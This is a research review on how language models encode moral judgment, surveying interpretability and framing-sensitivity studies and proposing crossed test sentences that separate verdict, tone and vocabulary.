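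The lens also supplies a direction that distinguishes the moral words from the words for other standards. Removing this direction, or swapping it for that of another standard, reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models. The gap on norm pairs fell by about half as much or not at all. The direction came from the category words, not the test pairs, so the team couldn't have tuned it to those pairs. These reductions are the study's best evidence for something specific to moral judgment, but the effect is small, and with "morally" in the prompt it was specific to moral pairs in only one model.

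A direction for moral relevance can also carry some negative tone. The team subtracted the average activation for norm phrases from the average for moral phrases, and adding the resulting direction made all 14 models more likely to call a matter moral. But when the models judged the phrases without the cue word, adding the direction made every kind of evaluation more negative. Each pair has a better and a worse version, so the verdicts should roughly cancel in the averages. The negative tone probably remains because moral subjects are grim. Even the better versions mention crying children and dying patients. A researcher who steers a model with such a direction to make it give morality more weight may only make its evaluations more negative.

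The team also found small groups of neurons that seemed specific to morality. Without the cue word, silencing a few hundred of them reduced the moral gap by 5% to 9% in four Llama models and left the other gaps almost unchanged. But moral and norm pairs differ in vocabulary and subject as well as in standard, so Liga and colleagues wrote two more sets of pairs to narrow down the cause.

In 73 pairs, the better and worse versions differed only in a neutral word, such as "with" and "without" or "before" and "after", or in a number. A made-up example is borrowing a bicycle with or without the owner's permission. Relative to each pair's gap, the neurons still had a specifically moral effect in two of the 14 models, Llama-3.2-1B (−6% on moral pairs and +1% on norm pairs) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (−3% and +2%). So the neurons in these two models don't respond only to charged words like "mocking".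 They could still be responding to how bad the whole situation is, because a neutral word can change that too.

The other set consists of *twins*, which describe the same act but differ in who bears the consequences. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is mostly a matter of prudence. Most of the neurons' apparent moral specificity disappeared on this set. In Llama-3.2-1B, silencing them reduced the gap by 5.9% for the moral twins and 5.4% for the prudent ones. The neurons seem to respond to the kind of danger more than to the moral standard.

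Other measures did distinguish the twins. When asked what the phrases were a matter of, the models gave more weight to moral words for the child's seatbelt and similar cases in 84% of 35 twins. A classifier trained on the hidden states of the original pairs picked the moral twin about 90% of the time. The models' verdicts differed less consistently: the verdict gap was clearly larger for the moral twin in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and clearly smaller in none. The models therefore represent whose safety is at stake, and their verdicts sometimes reflect it, but the components that the team could isolate explain little of the difference.

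*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* finds separate directions for different moral foundations. These results are compatible with that finding, because a hidden state can contain what a judgment is about while a shared set of heads produces the verdict. The results may not hold for current frontier models, because the largest model tested here has 14 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned models completed raw text instead of answering in their usual chat format.

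### Moral domain or general evaluation?

Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment. The classic evidence that they do comes from Elliot Turiel's work with children, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. Turiel described a transgression and asked whether it was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it or if it happened in another place or time. Children mostly said that hitting someone would be wrong regardless, but that chewing gum in class was wrong only while a rule forbade it. Children make this distinction by their fourth birthday, or by age three according to *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* (2020).

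Etiquette falls on the conventional side. *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* (2026) lists it with dress codes and public order among the rules that people agree on to coordinate their behavior, and notes that people usually judge breaking these rules to be less serious than breaking moral ones. However, *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* (2026) points out that even Turiel's tradition counts moral and conventional norms as two kinds of social norm.

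The general-evaluation view holds that moral judgment is one use of a broader capacity. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025) reports that the brain has no special architecture for moral values and tracks every kind of value with one system, though moral decisions also draw on regions that represent other people's intentions and feelings. Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* surveys work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science that has led many to conclude that moral judgment isn't a distinctive kind of judgment and doesn't come from one identifiable process.

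Experiments on disgust show how hard it is to separate moral wrongs from breaches of manners. Shaun Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. Many thought this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, which is much the same response that moral wrongs get. Nichols concluded that strong feeling makes a rule seem independent of authority. But when Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71% of participants thought the spitting negatively affected the other guests, and these participants were more likely to object despite the hosts' permission. Perceived harm could therefore explain the result as well as disgust could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether Turiel's test identifies moral judgments at all.

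Seriousness is another possible explanation. In a study by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker, children no longer treated moral and conventional breaches differently when the two were equally serious. Liga and colleagues made a similar comparison in their models, using moral and norm pairs whose worse versions the raters judged equally bad. The ratio of the heads' shares barely changed, at 0.99 with "morally" and 0.90 without it.

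The shared heads seem to favor the general-evaluation view, at least for these models, but the two sides disagree about more than whether an act is bad. The children Turiel questioned called both hitting and gum-chewing wrong, and distinguished them only when he asked what would happen if the rule changed. Liga and colleagues asked the models for a good or bad word, which can be the same for an immoral act and a rude one, and they take no side in the psychological debate. A test closer to Turiel's would add to each phrase that the host, the school or the law permits the act. If the model then stopped calling the rude remark bad but still called the theft bad, patching could show which components distinguish the two.

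## Does wording change the verdict when the act stays the same?

If a model excuses an act described warmly but condemns the same act described angrily, a direction that predicts its verdicts well will reproduce that fault. Several studies from 2026 test whether verdicts change with wording by keeping the act fixed and changing the narrator's feelings, the point of view or the form of the question. This is difficult because most rewrites also tell the reader something new about the act.

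### The same act with an added emotion

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing ones without broad agreement on the verdict. GPT-5.1 rewrote each situation twice, once with a positive emotion and once with a negative one, from a list of twelve. In one pair, the narrator buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter, either "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Other versions began with "out of" and an emotion, or with an adverb such as "angrily". No version explained why the narrator felt that way. Seven models then rated every version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

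The team also used 1,008 claims from the justice part of the ETHICS benchmark. These come in groups of four that differ by a few words, and two claims in each group are reasonable and two are unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to buy dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. All four claims in a group received the same pair of emotions.

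The table shows the average change in the Reddit ratings and how often an emotion changed which half of a justice group the model rated higher.

| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Order changed, positive | Order changed, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
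| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |

Positive emotions raised the average rating in six of the seven models, and negative emotions lowered it in five. The average changed most in the two smallest models and least in the two strongest, so Saim and Jiang conclude that more capable models are less susceptible. That is plausible, but seven models is a small sample. The average change can also be near zero when individual ratings move in both directions. Gemini-3-Flash's individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so emotions did affect many of its ratings.

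The paper's headline result, that emotion can reverse up to 20% of binary moral judgments, is the figure for Llama-3.1-8B with negative emotions. It refers to groups of claims, not single judgments. For each group, the team computed the gap between the average ratings of the reasonable and unreasonable claims:

$$G = \bar s_{\text{reasonable}} - \bar s_{\text{unreasonable}}$$

A reversal is a change in the sign of $G$. If an emotion simply added the same amount $t$ to every rating, $t$ would cancel out and nothing would reverse:

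$$(\bar s_{\text{reasonable}} + t) - (\bar s_{\text{unreasonable}} + t) = G$$

A general bonus for pleasant wording therefore can't explain the reversals. The emotion must have affected some claims more than others, or the ratings must have varied by chance. The formula also counts a group as reversed if the emotion corrected a wrong order or produced a tie. The reversal rates of 3% and 4% are low enough that asking the same question twice might produce them.

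### Is the emotion morally irrelevant?

Saim and Jiang left out the reasons for the emotions so that the emotions would signal only feeling. But an emotion can be evidence about the person who has it. "Out of anger" gives a motive, and remorse suggests that the narrator knows the act was wrong. The top of the rating scale also includes "praiseworthy", so models may rate the person as well as the act.

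Some of the results fit this reading better than a simple effect of valence. Remorse raised the ratings even though it is unpleasant. Relief is pleasant but often lowered them, perhaps because relieved people sound as if they expected to get into trouble. Compassion raised ratings the most. But valence matters too, because when the team left out relief and remorse, the average effect of negative emotions on Qwen-3-30B changed from +0.15 to −0.38, and the results for every other model also moved further in the direction that valence predicts.

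Four people rated 100 of the situations for comparison. Their average ratings were 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four followed the pattern typical of the models, but all four were more lenient when the narrator felt remorse. This suggests that people don't automatically rate an act lower because its narrator feels bad, though four raters are too few to establish how people in general respond.

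The rating prompt may have exaggerated the models' response. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt showed all three versions together and included an instruction to consider how much the added emotions changed the act's acceptability. This could reasonably be read as a request to find a difference. A cleaner test would rate each version in a separate conversation and give the emotion an unrelated cause, such as good weather.

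### Point of view and the word "not"

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how much verdicts change by chance. They asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was at fault in 2,939 posts from the same forum. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. The models gave different verdicts on 4% to 13% of posts even when the text was identical, so the edits themselves had little or no effect.

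Retelling a forum post from another point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts. One version used the third person, and another kept the first person but removed the forum's special vocabulary. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found that all of them preserved the moral conflict. Verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases, especially when the model had originally blamed nobody.

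The researchers also added single remarks to the posts. Models assigned more blame when narrators reported that most people thought they had overreacted, and often when narrators insisted that they had done nothing wrong. Sentiment alone doesn't explain the second result, because the insistence is at least as positive as the original post. The models seem to make inferences about the narrator, as they may have done with remorse.

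The form of the question also matters. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, presented 16 models with 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed with statements of the form "They should" or "They should not" do something. The study counts disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the act. By this measure, four small models endorsed the act 24% of the time when the statement used "should" and 77% when it used "should not".

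The models disagreed with about the same share of statements whether or not the wording included "not", which suggests that the rise in endorsement from 24% to 77% doesn't reflect a change in verdict. They disagreed with 76% of statements in the first wording, which counted as rejecting the act, and 77% in the second, which counted as endorsing it. They may have ignored the "not", or tended to disagree with any statement. Elkins and Chun also had people code a sample of the answers, and found that the agree-or-disagree measure overcounts real endorsement by 38%, partly because rejecting a prohibition isn't the same as recommending the act.

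A model can become more consistent without becoming less sensitive to framing. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model to argue consistently about moral questions. After training, its answers changed less when they reordered the material, but it accepted the user's framing more often (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%).

### A framing that a model encodes but doesn't use

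These studies look only at answers. *Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, also examines hidden states. It compares the pretrained version of Google's Gemma-3-4B, which has only learned to continue text, with the instruction-tuned version, which has also learned to respond to users. The researchers wrote 100 dilemmas based on *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each in a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version. They scored the models' judgments by subtracting the logit of "No" from the logit of "Yes" (a logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word). The sympathetic version scored 12.18 higher than the condemning one in the tuned model, but only 0.04 higher in the pretrained model.

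Four measurements trace where the difference comes from.

| Measurement | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for sympathetic or condemning framing, best layer | 92% | 97% |
| Cosine between the framing and judgment directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Share of the score difference that patching recovers, layer 20 | no shift to explain | 52% or 89% |
| Reduction in the shift after removing ten attention heads | no shift to explain | 59% |

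The probe shows that both models encode the framing. The second measurement compares the framing direction, which is the average hidden state for sympathetic texts minus the average for condemning ones, with the direction that favors "Yes" over "No" in the model's output:

$$\rho = \cos\big(\bar h_{\text{sympathetic}} - \bar h_{\text{condemning}},\; u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}\big)$$

Here $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the vectors the model uses to score the words "Yes" and "No". This cosine stayed close to zero at every layer of the pretrained model but rose sharply around layer 25 in the tuned model.

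For the third measurement, the researchers replaced the last token's hidden state in one framing with the hidden state from the other. Moving the state from the condemning text into the sympathetic one recovered 89% of the difference in score, and the reverse recovered 52%. The first swap may have had a larger effect because the tuned model leans towards "No" by default. For the fourth measurement, they replaced the outputs of ten heads in layers 23 to 25 with their averages. The shift fell from 12.18 to 5.04, while removing random sets of ten heads had almost no effect.

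The researchers conclude that instruction tuning connects an existing representation of moral framing to the model's judgment. This fits a more general difference between detecting a concept with a direction and steering the model with it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the best direction for detecting sentiment or truthfulness differed from the best one for steering it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

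A simpler explanation for the pretrained model's result, though, is that the model may not have been judging anything. The confidence interval for its shift is about 20 times narrower than the tuned model's, so its answers hardly varied with framing in any dilemma. Pretrained models often don't give a verdict without help. For instance, the warm-up sentences that Liga and colleagues used raised the probability of an evaluative next word in Llama-3.2-1B from 2–16% to 31–63%. If the pretrained Gemma doesn't favor "Yes" even for plainly justified acts, the lack of a framing effect shows only that it wasn't answering the question.

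### Are the framings only wording?

The sympathetic and condemning versions in *Decoded but Unused* differ in content as well as tone. In one dilemma, a leader unleashes a weapon that will kill most of humanity. The sympathetic version is his own account, in which every other nation has agreed to exterminate his people and he has found no alternative. The condemning version is told by a refugee boy whom the weapon kills. In another dilemma, a servant dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic version praises his courage, while the condemning one blames his masters for using a man who couldn't understand or refuse. The two versions are therefore about different people's acts, and a good judge could answer them differently.

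A control with ten dilemmas supports this reading. The researchers kept the length, style and emotional vocabulary the same across versions, and the shift was still 10.78. They take this to rule out length and style as the cause. The result also suggests that much of the effect comes from the content of the versions, such as the reasons for the act or who suffers from it.

Plain sentiment doesn't explain the result either. The researchers wrote 30 pairs of positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather. At layer 25, the direction separating positive from negative had a cosine of 0.02 with the judgment direction, compared with 0.31 for moral framing. The sympathetic version lowered the score in 17 dilemmas, and in 15 of those the wrongdoer was the narrator. Warm wording alone would have made these verdicts more lenient.

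Yet the framing direction isn't a verdict direction, since its cosine of 0.31 with the judgment direction leaves about 90% of its squared length ($1 - 0.31^2$) outside that direction. It also aligned much more strongly with "Yes" and "No" than with "right" and "wrong" (0.09) or "justified" and "unjustified" (0.07). Unrelated pairs such as "north" and "south" reached 0.05. Around layer 25, the framing direction seems to have more to do with the answer the model is about to give than with the concept of justification.

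The shift appeared in all ten instruction-tuned models tested, from 3.60 in Llama-3.1-8B to 17.75 in Qwen-2.5-32B, the largest. Larger models were steadier in Saim and Jiang's study, but not in this one. That isn't surprising if the framings contain real reasons, because a more capable model should respond to them.

### Setting words in Llama's neurons

Wording might also affect a verdict by changing a story's setting. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, studied the neurons most active on 54 moral prompts. They used Transluce, a platform that describes what each neuron responds to, and counted a neuron as ethical if its description contained words such as "moral", "harm" or "fairness".

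About 5% of the listed neurons counted as ethical, whatever the type of prompt. Many of the others matched the setting. For example, trolley problems activated large groups of neurons for railways, and a version with a military order activated a large group for military terms. Changing the means of stopping the trolley reordered the eight most active neurons somewhat more than changing who was on the tracks.

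Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's vocabulary may select a frame, such as medicine or law, within which the model forms its answer. They call the harmful version of this a "vocabulary trap", in which incidental words change the verdict although everything morally relevant stays the same. They can't show from their data that this happens, because they didn't intervene on any neurons and kept only one response per prompt. Some of the trolley variants also changed the moral problem, since deceiving the driver or bribing a bystander may be wrong in itself, unlike pulling a lever.

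A low share of ethical neurons doesn't mean that the model neglects ethics, since judging a medical dilemma well requires medical knowledge. The labels don't simply follow moral words in the prompt. The most active ethical neuron ranked only 78th overall for a request to rank Haidt's moral foundations, but typically third for the trolley prompts, which contain almost no moral terms. However, the recordings include the model's answers, which may have supplied the moral terms.

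### Polite and rude phrasing

Liga and colleagues' etiquette pairs tested how rude behavior is judged, which is separate from how politely a sentence is phrased. Someone can politely ask for help with a theft or rudely demand that the thief return the money.

Researchers mostly measure politeness from cues in the text. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) uses a scale from −2 to +2, on which thanks, apologies and hedges raise a request's score, and bare commands and curt phrasing lower it. Complaints and blame also lower the score, which mixes politeness with sentiment and moral criticism. A direction built from these scores would probably overlap with a moral direction for that reason alone.

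Different kinds of politeness may also overlap with sentiment to different degrees. In the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory, speakers can be polite by showing warmth or by avoiding imposition, such as by hedging. Warmth is pleasant almost by definition, whereas hedging needn't be. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites a finding that language models rely heavily on the second kind, including hedging, even where people prefer to build rapport.

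Experiments that vary politeness and keep the content fixed have mostly tested accuracy rather than moral judgment. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, rewrote 50 questions in five tones. ChatGPT-4o answered 80.8% correctly in the politest tone and 84.8% in the rudest, a difference of two questions in 50. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested three other models and found mostly non-significant differences between tones.

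Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Black Box to Controller*, used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small to find features that were active more often in polite text than in impolite text, or the reverse. Steering polite prompts towards rudeness raised the share of impolite continuations from 4.8% to 52.4% but made the text less fluent. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) instead extracts concepts from opposed words, such as "sorry" and "shut-up" for politeness and "praise" and "blame" for approval.

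No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much a direction for polite phrasing overlaps with a moral or sentiment direction. Chen and colleagues steered politeness and sentiment separately and didn't compare the features. In one of their examples, strong steering towards negative sentiment produced a string of insults, which may be a sign that the two overlap.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found that scales such as beautiful–ugly overlap in the middle layers of Llama models much as they do in Gemma's word vectors, with the same side effects from steering. They don't discuss politeness, but a polite–rude scale would probably behave the same way.

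Measuring the overlap between politeness and morality directions requires a baseline. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) reports that the directions for different aspects of style, including tone, vocabulary and syntax, are all strongly similar because they share a component. A high cosine between politeness and morality would mean little if politeness had the same cosine with sentence structure.

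### When the model's own verdict includes tone

Suppose that a model's verdict $V$ depends on how right an act is, $R$, and on the tone of the text, $T$:

$$V = R + \lambda T$$

A direction that reproduced $V$ perfectly would be faithful to the model. Its scores for two tellings of the same act would nevertheless differ by

$$V_1 - V_2 = \lambda\,(T_1 - T_2)$$

The average gap between Qwen-3-8B's ratings of the versions with positive and negative emotions was 2.36 points on a seven-point scale. A direction that matched its ratings exactly would have the same gap. For GPT-5.1 the gap was 0.36, so the problem is much smaller, at least for this kind of emotion.

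Whether the tone component counts as an error depends on what the direction is for. A researcher predicting the model's answers should keep it, because removing it would make the predictions worse. In a monitor that flags wrongdoing, it causes false alarms and missed cases. High agreement with the model's verdicts therefore can't show that a direction tracks right and wrong.

Some rewrites should change the score. The servant's inability to refuse is a reason to judge his masters more harshly, so a direction that did not reflect it would miss part of the verdict.

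## How should test sentences be built to separate verdict, tone and vocabulary?

Statistical analysis can't separate verdict from valence when the two are perfectly correlated, as they were in Cho and colleagues' original sentences. Researchers therefore need sentences in which verdict, tone and vocabulary vary separately.

### Crossing verdict with valence

A crossed set contains four kinds of sentence in equal numbers: pleasant and right, painful but right, pleasant but wrong, and painful and wrong. In the coordinates of the toy example, with verdict first and valence second, these are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The difference of means is

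$$\frac{(1,1)+(1,-1)}{2}-\frac{(-1,1)+(-1,-1)}{2}=(1,0)-(-1,0)=(2,0)$$

The verdict direction from the crossed set contains no valence. If the set had only pleasant right acts and painful wrong ones, the difference between right and wrong would be (2, 2), with as much valence as verdict. In the crossed set, pleasant minus painful gives (0, 2), a valence direction for comparison.

The four kinds must count equally. Suppose that a share $q$ of the right acts are pleasant and the same share of the wrong acts are painful. Then subtracting one overall average from the other gives

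$$(2,\; 2(2q-1))$$

which is (2, 1.6) when $q$ is 90%. Averaging each kind separately, and then combining the four averages with equal weight, brings the result back to (2, 0). The cost is more noise, because the averages for the rarer kinds come from few sentences.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) applies the same design to a different confound. Some directions in a model's activations seem to show whether its answer is correct, but a model usually judges its correct answers to be correct, so these directions might show only the model's judgement. Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four models, picked one correct and one incorrect answer, and asked the model whether each was correct. Keeping only confident replies gave four kinds of answer, including correct answers that the model judged incorrect and incorrect answers that it judged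 correct.

On those conflicting cases, the usual direction often ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected. Lu also subtracted the average activation for all incorrect answers from the average for all correct ones, regardless of what the model believed. That direction followed the model's belief in all eight tests on a new subject (from mathematics to films, or the reverse). Moral directions built from ordinary good and bad deeds could fail in the same way when a right act is painful or a wrong act is pleasant.

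Lu's algebra also answers a worry about crossed sets, which is that the mixed kinds are unusual. Let $r$ be 1 for right and −1 for wrong, and $v$ be 1 for pleasant and −1 for painful. Suppose that the hidden state is

$$h = r\,y + v\,u + r v\,w$$

where $y$ carries the verdict, $u$ the valence, and $w$ anything that depends on the combination, such as surprise at a pleasant wrong. Averaging over the four kinds, right minus wrong is $2y$. Surprise cancels because each side contains one ordinary kind and one surprising kind.

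However, a clean subtraction doesn't guarantee a useful direction. When Lu separated correctness from belief in this way, the belief direction still worked on the new subject, but the correctness direction ranked the conflicting cases slightly worse than chance. A verdict direction without valence might also work only on the topics used to build it.

The arithmetic also assumes that pain and pleasure are equally strong on both sides. If the painful right acts average only −0.6 on valence and the pleasant wrongs only 0.6, the difference is (2, 0.4), which again includes some valence. An experiment on disgust shows that this is likely. *Temporal Dynamics of Disgust and Morality* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2013) crossed wrongness with disgust in 224 short statements. For example, a person at a party was drinking blood (wrong and disgusting), stealing money (only wrong), drinking urine (only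 disgusting) or drinking water (neither). A separate group of 59 people mostly agreed with these categories, but they called the merely disgusting acts immoral more often than the neutral ones, and also called the merely wrong acts disgusting more often than the neutral ones.

### Changing the words and keeping the act

The test sentences also need to vary vocabulary separately, because a direction could pass the valence test and still depend on words like "selfish". Each version can describe the act neutrally and then end with "That was wrong", "That was selfish", or no comment. This is safer than describing the act once with a thick word and once neutrally, because McDowell's argument suggests that no neutral description matches a thick word exactly.

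In some of the comments, the word's usual evaluation should conflict with the verdict. In the cancellability experiments, simply denying the evaluation sounded contradictory, so reversing it through context is more natural. For example, calling the neighbour's answer to the violent husband "honest" applies a positive word to a wrong act. Reuter and colleagues note that philosophers have also debated whether "too" and "not enough" can reverse a thick word's evaluation, as in "too courageous" and "not rude enough". These phrases are convenient because they change very few tokens.

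A thick word can also appear without the narrator using it to judge anyone. In "Ana called him selfish", the judgment is Ana's, and she may be mistaken. In "He looked up 'selfish' in the dictionary", nobody judges anyone. The dictionary sentence should produce almost no response along a verdict direction, but it will trigger a vocabulary detector.

### A broken promise in nine versions

In the table, Leo breaks the same promise in every sentence except the last, so neither the topic nor the phrase "had promised" indicates the verdict. The first eight items begin "Leo had promised to meet Ana at noon." The scores are the values expected under each reading if the direction measures only that property.

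| Continuation | Verdict | Valence | Evaluative words | Moral relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Instead he helped a lost boy find his mother, who hugged them both. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B. Instead he held a dying crash victim's hand until the ambulance came. | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C. Instead he ate cherries with friends on a sunny beach. | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D. Instead he watched videos of plane crashes with friends. | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
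| E. As C, then: That was wrong. | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| F. As C, then: That was selfish. | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| G. As C, then: He was honest with her about the reason. | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H. As B, then: Ana, who hadn't heard about the crash, called him selfish. | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| I. Leo had no plans at noon, so he ate cherries with friends on a sunny beach. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sentences A to D are the crossed set. B and C are the most informative pair, because B scores higher on a verdict direction and C scores higher on a valence direction. If F scores well below C on a direction but E scores about the same as C, that direction responds more to thick words than to thin ones. H should score close to B, since Ana's complaint is based on a mistake. C and I describe the same afternoon and differ only in whether Leo had promised to be elsewhere.

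The table simplifies in places. "Selfish" is an unpleasant word, so F is probably a little less pleasant than C. Honesty with Ana may also make G slightly less wrong. More seriously, Leo helps a stranger in A and B but nobody in C and D, so a direction that tracks helping would score the crossed set the same way as one that tracks the verdict. Other sets need different reasons for the verdict. For example, Ana might have released Leo from his promise, or Leo might have gone to the beach to avoid repaying her.

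Most studies read activations at the last token, so all the items should also end alike. Adding the same neutral sentence to each, such as "This happened on a Tuesday", prevents the direction from simply reflecting the difference between final words like "beach" and "selfish".

### Controls and matching

The test set needs sentences with no moral content alongside the promise sentences. Reuter and colleagues' word lists are a good start because they include value-associated words, such as "shiny" and "broken", and non-moral evaluative words, such as "wise" and "stupid".

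Events that are pleasant or unpleasant but have no moral content, such as good and bad luck, can serve as controls. Shirai and Watanabe (2024), in *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, wrote 389 short episodes about what a person does or experiences, including 89 pleasant, unpleasant or neutral ones without moral content. On a scale from 1 to 9, the pleasant ones averaged 6.88 for valence and the unpleasant ones 3.43, while their morality ratings were much closer, at 5.83 and 4.99. Valence can evidently vary a good deal with only a small effect on perceived morality.

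Matching then removes differences that have nothing to do with the question:

- **Length.** Yang and colleagues matched the number of words, but tokens matter more for a language model.
- **Topic and template.** Right and wrong acts should use the same settings and sentence patterns in similar proportions. Liga and colleagues also excluded any pair that shared half its content words with another, so that a few repeated phrases couldn't dominate.
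- **Animacy.** If the moral sentences are about people, the controls should be too, like the raffle pairs of Liga and colleagues.
- **Frequency.** Rare words can produce unusual hidden states whatever they mean.

A significance test is a poor way to check that two sets of words are matched. *Morphological Metaphor Mapping of Moral Concepts in Chinese Culture* found no significant difference in frequency between 20 moral and 20 immoral words, although the immoral words were 19% more frequent on average, a gap of more than a quarter of a standard deviation. With only 40 words, the test would usually miss a gap of that size, so it is better to report the gap and reduce it where possible.

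### Ratings and the retention rule

Other people need to check the researcher's labels. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, participants agreed with the intended label for 93% of the scenarios written as immoral and 88% of those written as moral. Agreement will probably be lower for right acts that are painful and wrong acts that are pleasant, so it makes sense to write extra sentences of those kinds.

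People should rate each sentence on three separate scales, for verdict, valence and moral relevance. A different group should use each scale, as in the study by Cho and colleagues. Shirai and Watanabe had the same people rate valence and then morality, or the reverse. *Emotion-Driven Moral Evaluation* also used the same people for both scales, with 31 students rating 230 Chinese words. Someone who has just rated an episode as extremely unpleasant may then rate it as more immoral than they otherwise would, which would make the two properties look harder to separate than they are.

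The number of raters needed depends on what they are judging. Five people can settle which of two acts is better. In the study by Liga and colleagues, agreement on this was 0.98, where 1 is perfect, while agreement on what kind of standard applied was 0.74. Matching average valence takes many more raters. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of five ratings has a standard error of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for the 41 raters per sentence that Cho and colleagues used.

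Researchers should write down the rule for keeping sentences before anyone sees a rating. Otherwise they can drop inconvenient items and justify it afterwards. Liga and colleagues' raters scored the five standards separately, so a pair could count as both moral and imprudent. To keep a pair, the team required agreement among the raters and a median moral score of at least 2 out of 3 for moral pairs or at most 1 for the others. The team ran the models on every candidate pair but didn't look at the results until the list was final, so the models' behavior couldn't influence the selection.

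For a crossed set, the rule could have these parts (the thresholds are only illustrative):

1. At least four-fifths of the raters give the intended verdict.
2. Average valence is at least one point from neutral on a seven-point scale, on the intended side.
3. Moral sentences average at least 2 out of 3 for moral relevance, and controls at most 1.
4. Among the sentences that pass, right and wrong acts differ by at most 0.2 points in average valence.

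Requiring control sentences to score zero on moral relevance would be too strict, because Shirai and Watanabe's participants rated even the neutral episodes as 25% to 28% relevant to each moral foundation. The sentences that pass selection also need ratings from a new group of people, because some will have passed by luck and their average ratings will move back towards the middle.

### What existing datasets offer

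ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), is the obvious source of ready-made sentences. The labels in its commonsense part come closest to a verdict, since they separate clearly wrong acts from the rest. But the rest includes both kind acts and ordinary errands, so the labels alone can't be used to compare right acts with wrong ones. The dataset also leaves out disputed subjects such as mercy killing, which would provide many painful but arguably right acts.

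Vocabulary alone predicts some of the commonsense answers. A baseline that averaged word vectors and ignored word order was 62.9% accurate on the ordinary test set and 44.0% on a harder one, where guessing would give 50%. The harder set is therefore a better test of a direction, because the usual association between words and verdicts doesn't help there and may mislead. Running the same baseline on a new crossed set would show whether the words in that set predict the verdict.

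The parts of ETHICS named after moral theories are less suitable. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as philosophers, relabelled 100 random items from each part. They disagreed with the original label for 19% of the utilitarian pairs, and thought that 17% of these pairs and 8% of the items on duties needed more context. Another 18% of the items on duties could be answered just by knowing what is physically impossible. With samples of 100, these figures could easily be off by several points. The larger problem is that the utilitarian labels track pleasantness, and they point out that only one form of utilitarianism, hedonism, equates value with pleasure. The utilitarian part can therefore supply a valence direction but not a moral one.

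Moral foundations corpora contain more natural language. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) contains 16,123 comments, each labeled by at least three trained annotators. Besides six foundations, the annotators could choose "thin morality" for a moral judgment that doesn't clearly refer to any foundation, such as calling someone "a good guy". A majority chose this label for 2,414 comments, so the corpus is a rare source of thin moral language in ordinary writing.

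The label has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, a comment with the label can also contain thick words, and a comment that condemns harm as "wrong" may be labeled care instead. Second, the label may include approval that isn't moral. Annotators gave it to 15% of comments in a forum about nostalgia, nearly as many as in a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly (17%). They applied care to 1% of comments in the nostalgia forum and 26% in the other. People who share fond memories call many things good, and annotators may have counted some of those comments as moral judgments.

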